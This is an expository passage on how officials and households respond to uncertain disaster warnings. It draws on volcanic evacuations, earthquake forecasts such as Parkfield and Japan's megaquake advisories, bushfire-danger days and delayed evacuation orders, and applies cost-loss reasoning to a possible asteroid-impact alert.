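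The evacuation cost about \$342 million in 1976 dollars, not counting uninsured belongings and grazing animals. That is about \$4,700 per evacuee, or more than \$25,000 at today's prices. In the central European example, a cost of \$25,000 a person instead of \$2,000 would raise the threshold for evacuating from 2.3% to about 29%. Most of the expense comes from months of lodging and lost work, so a forecast date saves money by letting officials keep the evacuation short.

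Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015) write in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* that some islanders still think officials exaggerated the danger for political reasons. The authorities already had a policy of moving the banana port from Basse-Terre, the administrative capital, to Pointe-à-Pitre, and the evacuation reinforced it. Many residents of Basse-Terre felt abandoned. Nobody has had to order another evacuation there, so it is unknown how this distrust would affect one.

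### Mount St Helens, 1980

Four years after Guadeloupe's prefect cleared a wide area, officials in Washington State closed a small area around Mount St Helens. Earthquakes began under the volcano on 20 March 1980, and by late April its north side was bulging outwards by about four feet a day.

According to *Karr v. State* (Court of Appeals of Washington, 1988), the US Forest Service designated a red zone, closed to nearly everyone, and a blue zone, open by day to people with permits. It had no power over state and private land, so it asked the governor, Dixy Lee Ray, to close the zones there, which she did on 30 April. The court rejected a claim by the representatives of 14 victims because the closure was a considered policy decision, for which the state could not be sued.

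Much of the nearby forest belonged to Weyerhaeuser, a timber company. The writer Steve Olson says in an interview, *Mistakes Led to Needless Deaths From Worst Volcanic Blast* (Worrall, 2016), that local officials chose not to restrict the company's logging, which left the edge of the danger zone only three miles from the volcano at its closest. *Mount St. Helens and Spirit Lake* (Ota, Snell and Zaitz, October 1980) reported that the western edge followed the boundary of the national forest, a zigzag line unrelated to the volcano.

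The scientists had also underestimated the blast. The geologist Barry Voight had warned that a blast could devastate up to 27 square miles. The blast on 18 May reached about 18 miles to the north-west and spread through almost a half-circle. In early April, the US Geological Survey (USGS) had said that the activity at that time was probably harmless to people more than 20 miles away on most sides. Closing everything within that distance would have covered the area the blast hit, but it would have shut down an industry for an unknown period.

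Only three of the 57 victims were inside the danger zone, and Ota and colleagues found that those three had permission to be there. Yet the day after the eruption, the governor said that many of the victims had deliberately ignored the warnings. Olson says that hundreds of loggers would have died if the eruption had come on a working day instead of a Sunday.

On Saturday 17 May the state emergency department sent the governor a proposal to enlarge the blue zone, and she had not acted on it when the volcano erupted the next morning. Olson thinks people died because of the delay. The court record makes that less certain, since the department wanted the larger zone because of possible floods along the river, and also proposed letting more people into both zones. The same Saturday, after weeks of harmless ash plumes, officials gave in to public pressure and let cabin owners visit their properties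 in the closed area, according to USGS's *Huge eruption of Mount St. Helens recalled*.

Cost still influences where officials draw such lines. When magma moved underground in Ethiopia in the winter of 2024–25, a scientific committee marked a danger zone extending four kilometres to either side of it. *Scientific response to the 2024–2025 dyke intrusions in the Fentale-Dofen Region, Ethiopia* reports that members knew lava could flow farther but chose that distance because evacuation would be expensive. Cost would also influence where officials set the outer edge of an impact zone.

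### Armero, 1985

Nevado del Ruiz is an ice-capped volcano in Colombia. Its eruptions can melt the ice and send lahars, fast flows of mud and rock, down the valleys. Lahars killed 636 people in 1595 and more than 1,000 in 1845 (Augliere, 2016, *Nevado del Ruiz eruption triggers deadly lahars*). People rebuilt on the same ground both times, and the town of Armero grew there.

The volcano became active again in November 1984. Tomblin, by then working for the United Nations, visited in March 1985 and recommended a seismograph and a hazard map. After a steam eruption in September, Colombia's geological institute made the map and circulated it about a month before the disaster. It showed that mudflows threatened the valley where Armero stood (*Nevado del Ruiz Volcano*).

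The National Research Council's *The Warning Period* (1991) reconstructs 13 November from interviews and written accounts, which do not agree on every detail.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 3 pm | The volcano throws up a column of ash |
| 5 pm | The regional emergency committee meets; ash falls on Armero |
| About 7 pm | Committee members ask the Red Cross to have Armero and two other towns prepared for evacuation; a storm begins |
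| About 7:30 pm | The regional Red Cross reportedly orders an evacuation by radio |
| Just after 9 pm | The main eruption starts |
| About 9:45 pm | The regional civil defence director tries to order an evacuation but cannot reach Armero by radio |
| About 10:30 pm | Other towns send radio messages that the flow is coming |
| After 11 pm | Mud reaches Armero |

More than 20,000 people died in Armero, a town of 29,000. Estimates of the deaths near Chinchiná, on the other side of the volcano, range from about 1,000 to 1,800. Most accounts put the total death toll at about 23,000. Many residents of Armero could have walked to higher ground in less than half an hour.

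Explanations for the failure to evacuate Armero differ. A USGS geologist quoted by Augliere stresses how little time there was, while Augliere blames the power cut, which broke communications. But some messages got through. A Red Cross worker in the regional capital was talking to the Armero office when the line went dead, and interviewers heard that the mayor was telling someone by radio that he saw little danger when the mud swept him away. He had reportedly expected a slow flow that would leave plenty of time. Earlier that evening, radio announcements and a priest had reportedly told people to stay calm and indoors. Residents depended on officials to warn them, and the officials did not understand the danger themselves.

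Voight (1990), in *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, puts more weight on earlier decisions. He concludes that the government was unwilling to bear the cost of an early evacuation or a false alarm, and that scientists could not predict the eruption's timing precisely enough to give a last-minute warning. Officials were due to review Armero's emergency plan on 15 November, two days after the eruption.

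Suppose that a night on the hillside cost each person the equivalent of \$100, that a life was worth \$1 million, and that a lahar would kill 70% of those who stayed. Under the cost-loss rule, leaving that evening would have been worthwhile if the chance of a lahar that night was more than about 1 in 7,000. An evacuation that began with the September eruption would have lasted two months, so a far higher probability would have been needed to justify it. A town therefore needs one plan for leaving at once and another for staying away for months.

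### Pinatubo, 1991

Almost nobody living near Pinatubo, in the Philippines, thought of it as a volcano, and it had last erupted about 500 years earlier. In April 1991, Aetas, the mountain's indigenous people, reported explosions on its slopes to the Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology (PHIVOLCS) through a nun who worked with them. American government scientists joined the institute later that month.

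The scientists could not promise to predict an eruption, so in May they introduced alert levels from 1 to 5 that described how serious the unrest was. They also produced a hazard map based on the largest past eruptions. *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*, by Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues, describes the sequence of events.

| Date in 1991 | Alert level | Evacuation radius | People who had moved |
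|---|---|---|---|
| Early April | none yet | 10 km | about 5,000 |
| 5 June | 3 | 10 km | about 10,000 move to camps, some for the second time |
| 7 June | 4 | 20 km on the west side | |
| 9 June | 5 | 20 km | about 25,000 |
| 10 June | 5 | 20 km | another 14,500 leave the American air base at Clark |
| 14 June | 5 | 30 km | 45,000 to 50,000 in camps, besides those from Clark |
| 15 June | 5 | 40 km | |

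The largest eruption came on 15 June. The scientists estimate that more than 20,000 of those who had left would certainly have died if they had stayed. Between 200 and 300 people died, about 180 of them under roofs that collapsed when a typhoon soaked the ash on them. The warnings had treated ash mainly as a nuisance.

The evacuation narrowly succeeded. Officials had planned to test the communication plan on 8 June, but the real alerts came first. Level 4 meant that an eruption was possible within 24 hours, and when none had come a day later, journalists complained that the prediction was wrong. The Level 5 alert was based partly on an observer's mistaken report of a pyroclastic flow, but it persuaded more people to leave in time. Punongbayan and colleagues later wished they had worried less about overstating the danger and more about speeding up preparations.

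Visible eruptions also helped persuade people to leave, but there would be no such visible sign of an approaching asteroid. Large explosions began on 12 June, and the number of evacuees grew by at least 20,000 between 10 and 14 June. Some left on orders, and others left out of fear or because they hoped for relief food.

Throughout the crisis, residents accused the scientists of seeking headlines, working for the US military or trying to grab land. The scientists' most effective tool was a video of real eruptions by the volcanologist Maurice Krafft, which they showed to everyone from villagers to the president. Viewers usually reacted with shock or denial at first, but some sceptics changed their minds. The scientists allowed only a short segment on broadcast television because they feared exaggerating the danger, and they later regretted that too. Before an asteroid impact, officials could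 show film of the Chelyabinsk explosion, but that blast was about 70 times weaker than the one in the central European example.

### Going back for animals and crops

PHIVOLCS interviewed 234 households around Pinatubo within a month of the eruption. Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues report in *People's Response to Eruption Warning* that all but five had eventually left, a higher rate than in any of the hurricane surveys.

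| Response to the evacuation order | Share of households |
|---|---|
| Left when and as officials advised | 58% |
| Left early or without an order | 11% |
| Left late | 23% |
| Sent some members away, or let some return | 6% |
| Never left | 2% |

People who delayed leaving or split up their households often did so to protect their livelihoods. It was harvest time, and some men wanted to bring in their crops to repay bank loans. One farmer told a reporter, "We fear the volcano, but if we left our carabaos, we'll die". Carabaos are water buffalo, which small farmers need for ploughing. Others had no transport, doubted that the eruption would reach them, or trusted their god, Apo Namalyari, to protect them. One group of Aetas could not read the signs on the evacuation buses, boarded the wrong ones twice and went back up the mountain in embarrassment.

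Evacuation worked best in communities that belonged to LAKAS, an Aeta organisation. It relayed every warning, and all its members in the survey left promptly except one old man, who chose to stay. LAKAS members had also been among the first to notice the volcano's unrest, which may partly explain why they left promptly.

Merapi, in Indonesia, shows how evacuees can undo an evacuation by going back. Its eruptions in October and November 2010 killed more than 300 people, and nearly 400,000 left their homes as officials widened the danger zone from 10 to 20 kilometres. Throughout the crisis, farmers went back up the slopes by day to feed cattle and cut grass. The government offered to buy threatened cattle, but such an offer removes a reason to return only if farmers believe they will be paid.

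Without such an offer, evacuees may sell at a bad time. When officials on Bali raised the alert at Mount Agung to its highest level in September 2017, some farmers sold livestock at a loss. About 70,000 people were supposed to leave, but more than 70,000 "shadow evacuees" also left from outside the exclusion zone, and evacuees sat in traffic for many hours (*The 2017–19 activity at Mount Agung in Bali (Indonesia)*).

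Officials can also let people return during set hours. From 6 September 1976, Guadeloupe's authorities opened the roadblocks from 5:30 in the morning until 6 in the evening so that people could work in most of the evacuated area, and they later installed sirens there. This would be safer before an asteroid impact than near a volcano, because farmers could tend animals until a fixed hour on the last day. La Soufrière could have exploded at any time while people were at work.

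Camps are also dangerous. About 500 Aeta children died of measles in the camps around Pinatubo, more than the eruption itself killed. Planners who count only deaths from the hazard would miss these. Vaccinating people before the move, providing clean water and using smaller sites would all cost little compared with the evacuation.

### Homes that people do not return to

In 1983 and 1984 about 40,000 people left Pozzuoli, a port west of Naples, although there was no eruption. The town lies inside Campi Flegrei, a wide volcanic basin, where the ground rose about 1.8 metres in two years and repeated earthquakes damaged buildings. Many residents never returned to the old centre and moved to Monteruscello, a district the government built a few kilometres away. The ground stopped rising at the end of 1984.

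The ground at Campi Flegrei, near Naples, has been rising again since about 2005. Italy raised the alert there to yellow, the second of four levels, in December 2012, and earthquakes of magnitude 4.6 shook the area in 2025. In 2017 *Probabilistic-numerical assessment of pyroclastic current hazard at Campi Flegrei and Naples city* reported that the area still had no operative emergency plan. Italy's civil protection department has since set out a national plan that covers about 500,000 people and allows 72 hours to move them: 12 to prepare, 48 for the journeys and 12 in reserve. Hospitals would be evacuated earlier, at the orange level.

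Any such plan could fail because there may be less than three days' warning. The 2017 study cites Rabaul, a similar volcano in Papua New Guinea, where 21 years of unrest preceded the 1994 eruption but the final acceleration came only hours beforehand. Officials in Naples may therefore have to choose between ordering half a million people to leave on weak evidence and waiting until it is too late to evacuate them.

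The danger kept returning to Grindavík, a fishing town of about 3,800 people in Iceland. Magma moved under the town on 10 November 2023, and officials evacuated it that night. Nine eruptions followed nearby between December 2023 and August 2025, and lava destroyed three houses in January 2024. Some residents and businesses came back between eruptions, but cracks had opened in the ground and nobody could say when the next eruption would start.

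In early 2024 Iceland's parliament created a company to buy homes, at 95% of their fire-insurance value, from residents who wanted to sell. It has bought more than 900. Families could then settle elsewhere without waiting to learn whether the town had a future, and no longer had to guard a house in a danger zone to protect their savings.

A similar purchase before an impact would mostly shift losses from owners to the state rather than add to them, because the blast would destroy the inner zone whoever owned it. If the asteroid missed, the state could sell the houses back. The scale would make the purchase difficult, because the inner zone in central Europe has about 800,000 residents, roughly 200 times as many as Grindavík. A government could instead promise to pay only if the impact happened, which would cost nothing after a miss. It would still have to make the promise early and credibly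 enough for people to leave their property behind.

### Agreed thresholds and trust

Guadeloupe, like Pinatubo, had an evacuation plan. The prefect issued it in March 1976, almost five months before he evacuated the area, and it included a map of the risk area and a list of evacuation centres. Komorowski and colleagues correctly note that no well-founded, accepted plan existed before the unrest. By August, though, the main problem was that scientists were publicly contradicting one another about whether the danger was real.

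At Pinatubo, only the director of PHIVOLCS could set the alert level. When an overseas colleague faxed in May that the earthquake swarm was not very dangerous, the team set his view aside because its gas measurements pointed to rising magma. Officials often misread what the levels said about timing, but they understood that level 4 was worse than level 3 and required people living near the volcano to leave. The alert levels had no numerical triggers, but they worked because civil and military authorities had begun to tie their own plans to them.

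Circular evacuation zones helped for the same reason. Few residents could interpret the hazard map, which followed valleys and ridges, so officials evacuated everyone within a given distance of the summit. This sent away some people who would have done better to stay and clear ash from their roofs, and it used transport that others needed more. A circle would suit an asteroid impact better, because a blast spreads fairly evenly over the ground.

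The effect on trust is harder to judge. The 1991 success made people quicker to act. In July 1992 PHIVOLCS raised the alert to level 5 for a slow extrusion of lava that threatened nobody outside the existing 10-kilometre zone. Some local officials assumed another explosion was coming and ordered villages beyond the zone to leave. Residents of one village refused, although the council had sent vehicles. They said that Apo Namalyari would protect them, so their refusal is not evidence of fatigue with false alarms. Punongbayan and colleagues thought that keeping the alert at 5 for months probably reduced their credibility somewhat, and they redefined the alert levels that December.

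Like the tornado surveys, the evidence from volcanoes indicates that a false alarm does some harm but does not destroy compliance. Guadeloupe suggests that people resent the combination of months of disruption, a forecast stated with near-certainty, and scientists who quarrel in public. If the prefect had said that the chance of a large eruption was about one in eight, many people would still have been angry about the evacuation, but they would have had less reason to think that anyone had misled them.

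### The crises nobody remembers

Famous volcanic crises are not a random sample. They became famous because many people died, many people moved, or scientists made a remarkably accurate forecast. Few of them are cases in which people stayed and no major eruption followed.

| | Most people left | Most people stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Major eruption | Pinatubo, 1991 | Nevado del Ruiz, 1985 |
| No major eruption | Guadeloupe, 1976; Pozzuoli, 1983–84 | rarely recorded |

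To judge officials who wait, we most need records of the times when nobody left and no eruption followed. Earthquakes have shaken volcanoes for years without an eruption, but few people write case histories of these times. If 19 towns waited safely for every Armero, waiting would look reasonable to a mayor. It could still be wrong, because one town in 20 would lose most of its people. We can't tell from the famous cases whether the real number of safe towns is 19, five or 100.

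Broader records only partly solve the problem. *The Human Impact of Volcanoes*, a review of events from 1900 to 2009, finds that the number of people affected rose after 1950, but attributes some of the increase to better reporting. *Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises* proposes estimating what else might have happened in each crisis, as Hincks and colleagues did for Guadeloupe. That would at least stop planners from calling an evacuation foolish merely because the volcano stayed quiet.

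Another approach is to run a forecasting method over a volcano's whole record, including the quiet years. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) does this for Ontake, in Japan, where an eruption killed about 60 hikers in 2014. Acting on every alert would have cut the losses by about 90%, with 40 false alarms. The estimate assumes officials would have acted promptly each time, and each false alarm would have closed only some trails and the summit. Forty evacuations like Guadeloupe's would have cost nearly \$14 billion in 1976 dollars.

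## Earthquake advisories and fire-danger days: a small chance for a named place

Some warnings cover a named region where the event will probably not happen soon. Most impact alerts would begin this way, with a chance of a few per cent spread along a corridor. Earthquake scientists and fire agencies have issued such warnings for decades, usually asking people to prepare and only sometimes to leave. Astronomers could give the exact time of an impact, but neither group can do this for an earthquake or a fire.

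### Parkfield: a 95% forecast that missed

Parkfield is a ranching settlement on the San Andreas fault in central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 22 years apart, so the next seemed due around 1988. In April 1985 the director of the US Geological Survey announced a more than 90% chance that it would come by 1993, with a smaller chance of a magnitude 7.

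The gaps between the earthquakes were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, which vary too much to support such a narrow window. The forecasters used a model that let them set aside the 1934 earthquake. By a rough calculation, the standard deviation of the five gaps is about 7 years, but it falls to 1.5 years if the 1934 earthquake is moved to 1944, where the pattern would have put it.

The window closed with no earthquake. LibreTexts' *Forecasts Instead of Predictions (The Parkfield Experiment)* treats this as the 5% outcome winning out over the 95% one. A panel of outside experts gave a better explanation in USGS's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond*. It concluded that the model was too simple and that the forecast should have allowed for the chance that the model was wrong. By then most estimates had settled at about 10% a year. At that rate, the chance of waiting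 nearly 12 more years is

$$(1 - 0.1)^{11.75} \approx 0.29$$

so the revised estimate fits what happened. The magnitude 6.0 earthquake came on 28 September 2004, with no alert beforehand.

An impact probability has a firmer basis than an earthquake forecast drawn from five gaps between past earthquakes, because the physics of orbits is well tested. But the public may trust a 95% impact forecast no more than a 95% earthquake forecast.

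### What households did about Parkfield

In 1988 California's emergency office mailed a brochure about the forecast to 122,000 households. Mileti, Fitzpatrick and Farhar (1990) surveyed about 940 of them in three towns for *Risk Communication and Public Response to the Parkfield Earthquake Prediction Experiment*. Coalinga and Paso Robles are each about 25 miles from Parkfield, and Taft is about 75 miles away. A 1983 earthquake had wrecked much of Coalinga, while the other two towns had no recent damage.

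Most people had heard of the forecast (94% in Coalinga, 86% in Paso Robles and 65% in Taft). Far fewer remembered that the earthquake was due by 1993 (45%, 40% and 23%). About half took some protective step, usually a cheap one.

| What people in Paso Robles did after hearing the forecast | Share |
|---|---|
| Found out what to do during an earthquake | 31% |
| Stockpiled emergency supplies | 27% |
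| Moved household items to safer places | 15% |
| Made a family emergency plan | 14% |
| Made the house more resistant | 10% |
| Bought earthquake insurance | 10% |
| Delayed large purchases or investments | 3% |
| Formed a neighbourhood group | 1% |

Mileti and colleagues report that Coalinga's residents did the most to prepare. They were the most likely to buy insurance, which 20% did, and to make changes to their houses. But people in Paso Robles were more likely to have stockpiled supplies since the forecast, perhaps because many in Coalinga had already done so after the 1983 earthquake.

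These shares are probably too high for the whole population. Households that cared about earthquakes were more likely to return the questionnaire. The researchers also had no similar town without a forecast for comparison, and some people would have bought insurance or a torch anyway.

The survey also tested Mileti's account of how a warning leads to action, and the same sequence appeared in all three towns. Mileti and Fitzpatrick (1992) report in *The Causal Sequence of Risk Communication in the Parkfield Earthquake Prediction Experiment* that official information, repeated through other channels, led people to ask around, and that they acted once they had formed their own view of the risk. A single survey cannot establish that order, because people who strapped down a water heater may remember the advice better after following it.

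Some planners had feared a far stronger reaction. In an imagined scenario that Time described, set in 1979 and 1980, scientists give an 80% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 7 in a stated month, and later name the week. About 60% of residents leave, house prices fall and unemployment climbs. In the three towns, only 2% to 3% of people had even put off a large purchase. The two cases differ in a way that matters for asteroids. The scenario had a date and a destructive earthquake, while the Parkfield earthquake was expected to be moderate and its window lasted for years, too long for anyone to stay away throughout.

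### A 37% chance within three days

The Parkfield scientists also planned short-term alerts. The highest level meant at least a 37% chance of the earthquake within 72 hours. A magnitude 4.7 earthquake triggered the first alert at this level at 10:28 pm on 19 October 1992, and the state's emergency office received the notice within half an hour. By the last morning of the alert, the estimated chance had fallen to about 5%.

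For *Social Response to the First "A" Alert of the Parkfield Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (1992), Fitzpatrick and O'Brien reached the area on the second day, visited 13 towns and recorded more than 27 interviews. Their sample was not representative, so their findings describe kinds of behaviour rather than how common each was.

Organisations with a written plan followed it. Fire crews parked their engines outside stations that might collapse, nearly every school held a drill, and hospitals checked their generators. Senior officers valued the exercise. Many firefighters and police officers thought it was a nuisance, though some of those police officers had gone home and secured their glassware. The main electricity company did almost nothing, reasoning that it could not know in advance what would break.

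Residents bought water and batteries, and shops in Coalinga ran out of both. Some people took pictures off the walls, but residents otherwise kept to their daily routines. People who had felt the magnitude 4.7 earthquake did more to prepare than those who had not.

A high probability does not justify an evacuation when the event would hurt few people, so staying at home was the right choice. Officials had not asked for anything else. The expected earthquake would have broken windows and chimneys in Parkfield and done perhaps slight damage in the nearest towns. If it would have killed one resident in 100,000, a 37% chance of it gave each resident a risk of death of about 1 in 270,000. If three days away cost \$500 and a life is valued at \$10 million, leaving is worth the cost only when that risk is above 1 in 20,000.

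Fitzpatrick and O'Brien thought that the percentage did harm and would have preferred officials simply to tell people that the risk had risen. In their view, people took the percentage as a measure of how unsure the scientists were and decided for themselves whether the danger applied to them. Mileti and Fitzpatrick likewise suggest that the public may have treated the long-term risk as a yes-or-no matter. In the laboratory experiments, by contrast, players who were given a probability made better decisions. But those players had to choose every round, while a Paso Robles resident could ignore the number.

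No one interviewed complained that the scientists had cried wolf, although the researchers left five days after the alert expired. The scientists issued a second top-level alert in November 1993, and again the expected earthquake did not follow.

### Iben Browning's date

In 1990 a forecast with no scientific basis produced a bigger reaction than Parkfield's. Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, gave a 50% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 near New Madrid, Missouri, on 2 or 3 December, give or take two days. Browning thought tides in the solid Earth would trigger it. The area had enormous earthquakes in 1811 and 1812, so it was a plausible place for another, but there was no good reason to expect one on those dates.

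Seismologists had estimated a 50% chance of a magnitude 6 or larger earthquake in the region within 15 to 30 years. Spread evenly over that time, that is a chance of between 1 in 3,200 and 1 in 1,600 in any five days. Browning's figure was therefore at least 800 times too high, and the larger earthquake he named was even less likely.

*Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993) traces how people came to believe Browning's forecast. Most seismologists at first ignored it, hoping it would fade. David Stewart, a geophysicist who ran an earthquake centre at a Missouri university, told reporters that nobody could ignore Browning's record of successes, but none of those successes held up when others checked. Some emergency managers did not care whether the forecast was sound. The public safety director in Sikeston,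 Missouri, said of Browning, "Even if he isn't correct, he's doing a great service for emergency preparedness". A magnitude 4.7 earthquake near Cape Girardeau on 26 September then seemed to many people to confirm the forecast.

An expert panel refuted Browning point by point on 18 October, nearly five months after a group of state emergency agencies asked for an evaluation. School closures then accelerated. Many schools closed because they expected high absenteeism, which would have cut their state funding, and parents took the closures as a sign that the danger was real. Memphis State University put a rebuttal in every packet of safety advice it sent out. Spence and colleagues describe a subjective impression that people around Memphis were calmer.

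People prepared on a scale that no official campaign had achieved:

- Missouri homeowners paid nearly \$22 million to add earthquake cover to their policies.
- State Farm, an insurer, received about 2,000 applications a day in Missouri before the date and about 50 a day afterwards.
- One Red Cross chapter in the St Louis area nearly exhausted its stock of 230,000 preparedness guides.

Some people also left. Travel agents were busy a week beforehand with people planning to be out of town, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Madrid Quake Prediction Makes Some Shake While Others Want to Party*. Spence and colleagues write that many residents went somewhere safer, and that up to 40,000 pupils in Missouri alone missed school on 3 December. The departure rate is unknown because nobody counted the people who left, and most of the absent pupils may have been at home. One family from Marked Tree,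 Arkansas, went to Nashville to avoid the earthquake, and their house burned down while they were away.

Browning's forecast is the most like an impact alert of these cases in that it gave a date, so a worried family could escape the whole danger by going away for one long weekend. That is probably partly why people left the area after his forecast but apparently not after the Parkfield forecast, which had far better science behind it. The comparison is loose, since Browning also predicted a much worse earthquake and got far more news coverage.

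John Farley, a sociologist at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, ran telephone surveys in St Louis, Cape Girardeau and Sikeston. They ran from about six weeks before the date to more than two years after it, according to Grantome, a database of research grants. In October 1990, 51% of 582 people thought an earthquake very likely within 10 to 15 years. By February 1991 the share had fallen to 34.6% (Southeast Missourian's *Quake, rattle and roll* (1998)). In May 1993 fewer than 11% of people in the St Louis area were very concerned about the risk. Local officials told the newspaper that many residents had let their emergency kits deteriorate.

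The fall in belief was partly justified, because the seismologists' estimate works out at roughly 25% to 45% over 10 to 15 years, which is too low to call "very likely". The neglected kits were still a real loss. Some gains lasted, because insurance can be renewed and a house stays bolted to its foundation, but people have to keep replacing water and batteries, and they need to see a reason to do it.

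### Japan's one-week advisories

Japan has built an earthquake advisory system around small probabilities. The Nankai Trough, off its southern coast, produces earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more that send tsunamis ashore within minutes. When a strong earthquake strikes nearby, the Japan Meteorological Agency asks a panel of experts whether that earthquake has raised the chance of a much larger one.

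The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first "megaquake advisory" on 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Miyazaki. It estimated the chance of a larger earthquake from past earthquakes worldwide. Of 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, six were followed within a week by one of magnitude 7.8 or more nearby, or about 1 in 240. In an ordinary week, the chance of such a large earthquake at the Nankai Trough is about 1 in 1,000.

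The government told people to carry on with daily life for a week while checking their supplies, furniture and escape routes. It did not ask anyone to leave. Shops ran short of bottled water, as they had in Coalinga, and some travellers cancelled summer holiday trips. Central Japan Railway ran its bullet trains more slowly on part of the line, and the resort town of Shirahama closed its beaches at the height of the season. No larger earthquake struck that week, and the government ended its special call for vigilance on 15 August.

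Much of the cost came from organisations that had no clear rule for a 1 in 240 chance and each chose their own response. In August 2025 the government revised its guidance to clarify that businesses and transport should generally keep running during an advisory. After an earthquake of about magnitude 8 on part of the fault, officials would issue a separate, higher-level alert and ask people who could not outrun a tsunami to move out for a week.

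Japan has a similar system for its northern coast. On 8 December 2025 a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori led to the first advisory there, with a stated chance of about 1% that a magnitude 8 or larger earthquake would follow within a week. Officials again asked people to be ready to flee while continuing their normal lives. No larger earthquake came that week.

If the estimate of 1 in 240 is right, more than 99% of such advisories will not be followed by the earthquake they warn of. Evacuating each time would be ruinous, but checking a torch and a route uphill takes only an hour. The same reasoning applies to the long early stage of an impact alert.

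### Leaving before there is a fire

When the highest fire-danger rating is forecast, Australian fire agencies advise people in high-risk areas to leave the night before or early that morning, even if nothing is burning. Victoria introduced this advice after Black Saturday, 7 February 2009, when bushfires killed 173 people. The state's earlier policy told households to prepare and then either stay to defend the house or leave early. Victoria called the top rating "Code Red" until 2022, when the whole country adopted the name "Catastrophic".

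Joshua Whittaker, John Handmer and colleagues interviewed more than 600 people affected by Black Saturday and surveyed about 1,300 households by post. Many residents knew that their area was at risk but had no firm plan, and many waited until the fire threatened them directly. Research on later days of extreme danger has generally found that only a small minority leave before a fire starts. The advice to leave early is hard to follow because people have jobs, animals and houses to look after, the rating covers a whole district, and on most such days no fire comes near them.

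Some households plan to leave as soon as a wildfire threatens and others plan to stay and defend their homes, but a sizeable group plans to decide when it knows more. American fire researchers call this "wait and see". Official practice in the United States partly encourages it. When forecasters issue a red flag warning for hot, dry and windy weather, the usual advice is to avoid starting fires and get ready, and evacuation orders come after a fire has started.

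The day before the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, forecasters warned of a "particularly dangerous situation". The Palisades and Eaton fires began on 7 January, killed about 30 people and destroyed more than 16,000 buildings. Even people in Pacific Palisades who thought they had left promptly were too late to avoid the traffic. Drivers got stuck and abandoned their cars, and a bulldozer had to push the cars aside to let fire engines through.

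### Whether staying was a mistake

The cases broadly support the idea that more people make cheap preparations but few leave. However, the increase in preparation was smaller than shortages in shops suggest. In the Parkfield towns, about a quarter of households stockpiled supplies and 10% to 20% bought insurance. Browning's forecast did lead some people to leave, although nobody knows how many.

| Warning | Stated chance | Advice | What people did |
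|---|---|---|---|
| Parkfield, 1985 | over 90% within about eight years | Prepare | About half took some step |
| Parkfield, October 1992 | at least 37% within three days | Check supplies, follow the news | Bought water and batteries, kept to routines |
| Browning, 1990 (unfounded) | 50% within about five days | Mostly prepare | Bought insurance and supplies, and an unknown number left |
| Nankai Trough, August 2024 | about 0.4% within a week | Prepare, carry on | Bought supplies, some cancelled trips |
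| Top fire-danger day, Australia | none for any one house | Leave early | Only a small minority left |

In four of the five cases in the table, staying was compatible with the official advice, so the low rates of leaving are little evidence of disobedience. Only the fire-danger days can be used to test compliance.

Whether a household should leave depends on how likely it is to be hit and how quickly it could get away. Suppose a fire has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a given house on a top-rated day, and 2% of people caught there would die. The risk of staying is then 1 in 50,000. If a day away costs \$200 and a life is valued at \$10 million, the benefit of leaving exactly equals its cost. A healthy couple with two roads out could reasonably stay. A frail person at the end of a single forest road should go, because their chance of dying could easily be ten times as high.

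The same calculation gives different results for different Japanese households. Suppose that a great earthquake would kill 10% of residents in a low-lying street where the tsunami arrives before old people can climb to safety. If the chance of that earthquake during the week is 1 in 240, each resident's risk of death is about 1 in 2,400, which would justify spending \$2,000 a head to move out. A family in a sturdy house on high ground might face a risk 100 times smaller. Nationwide advice to carry on is right for most people but too weak for the few who could not escape in time, and officials could identify those people beforehand.

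"Wait and see" is a poor plan for fire because the next warning people get may be the sight of the fire, minutes away. With an asteroid, a household that had weeks left could usually wait for the next observations and lose little. In the last few days waiting would no longer be safe, and a family that still wanted to see the danger first would be leaving too late, like the drivers in Pacific Palisades.

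## When officials delay the order

When officials delay an evacuation order, even households that leave as soon as they hear it have less time to get out. Before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, officials in New Orleans had adequate warning 56 hours before landfall, but the mayor did not order everyone out until 19 hours before landfall, when two-thirds of the lead time had passed. The table compares that case with four later ones, with times given in local time.

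| | Forecast | Advice inside government | Order or alert | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans, August 2005 | Friday night | Saturday evening: the head of the National Hurricane Center phones the governor and mayor | Sunday, 11 am | Monday, about 6 am |
| Ahr valley, Germany, 14 July 2021 | 5:17 pm: highest flood warning level | Before 8:30 pm: forecast of nearly 7 metres | About 11:10 pm | Evening in the upper valley, about 2:30 am at the river's mouth |
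| Lee County, Florida, September 2022 | Sunday, 11 pm: storm surge watch | Monday: a forecaster presses the county | Tuesday, 7 am | Gales Tuesday, 11 pm; landfall Wednesday, 3:05 pm |
| Valencia, Spain, 29 October 2024 | About 7:30 am: red rain warning | 5 pm: emergency committee meets | 8:11 pm | Afternoon inland, about 6:30 pm near the city |
| Kerr County, Texas, 4 July 2025 | 1:14 am: flash flood warning | 4:22 am: a firefighter asks for a phone alert | No county evacuation order before the flood | River peaks at Hunt about 5:10 am |

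Investigators and journalists chose the forecasts in the second column after the event, so those forecasts look more prominent here than they did among everything else officials were handling that day.

### New Orleans, 2005

The figures of 56 and 19 hours come from *A Failure of Initiative*, the 2006 report of a US House select committee. The committee found that Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, and the mayor, Ray Nagin, had not played down the danger. On Saturday evening Blanco said on television that people in the city would not survive a surge of 15 to 20 feet. Nagin urged people to leave but kept the evacuation voluntary until Sunday morning.

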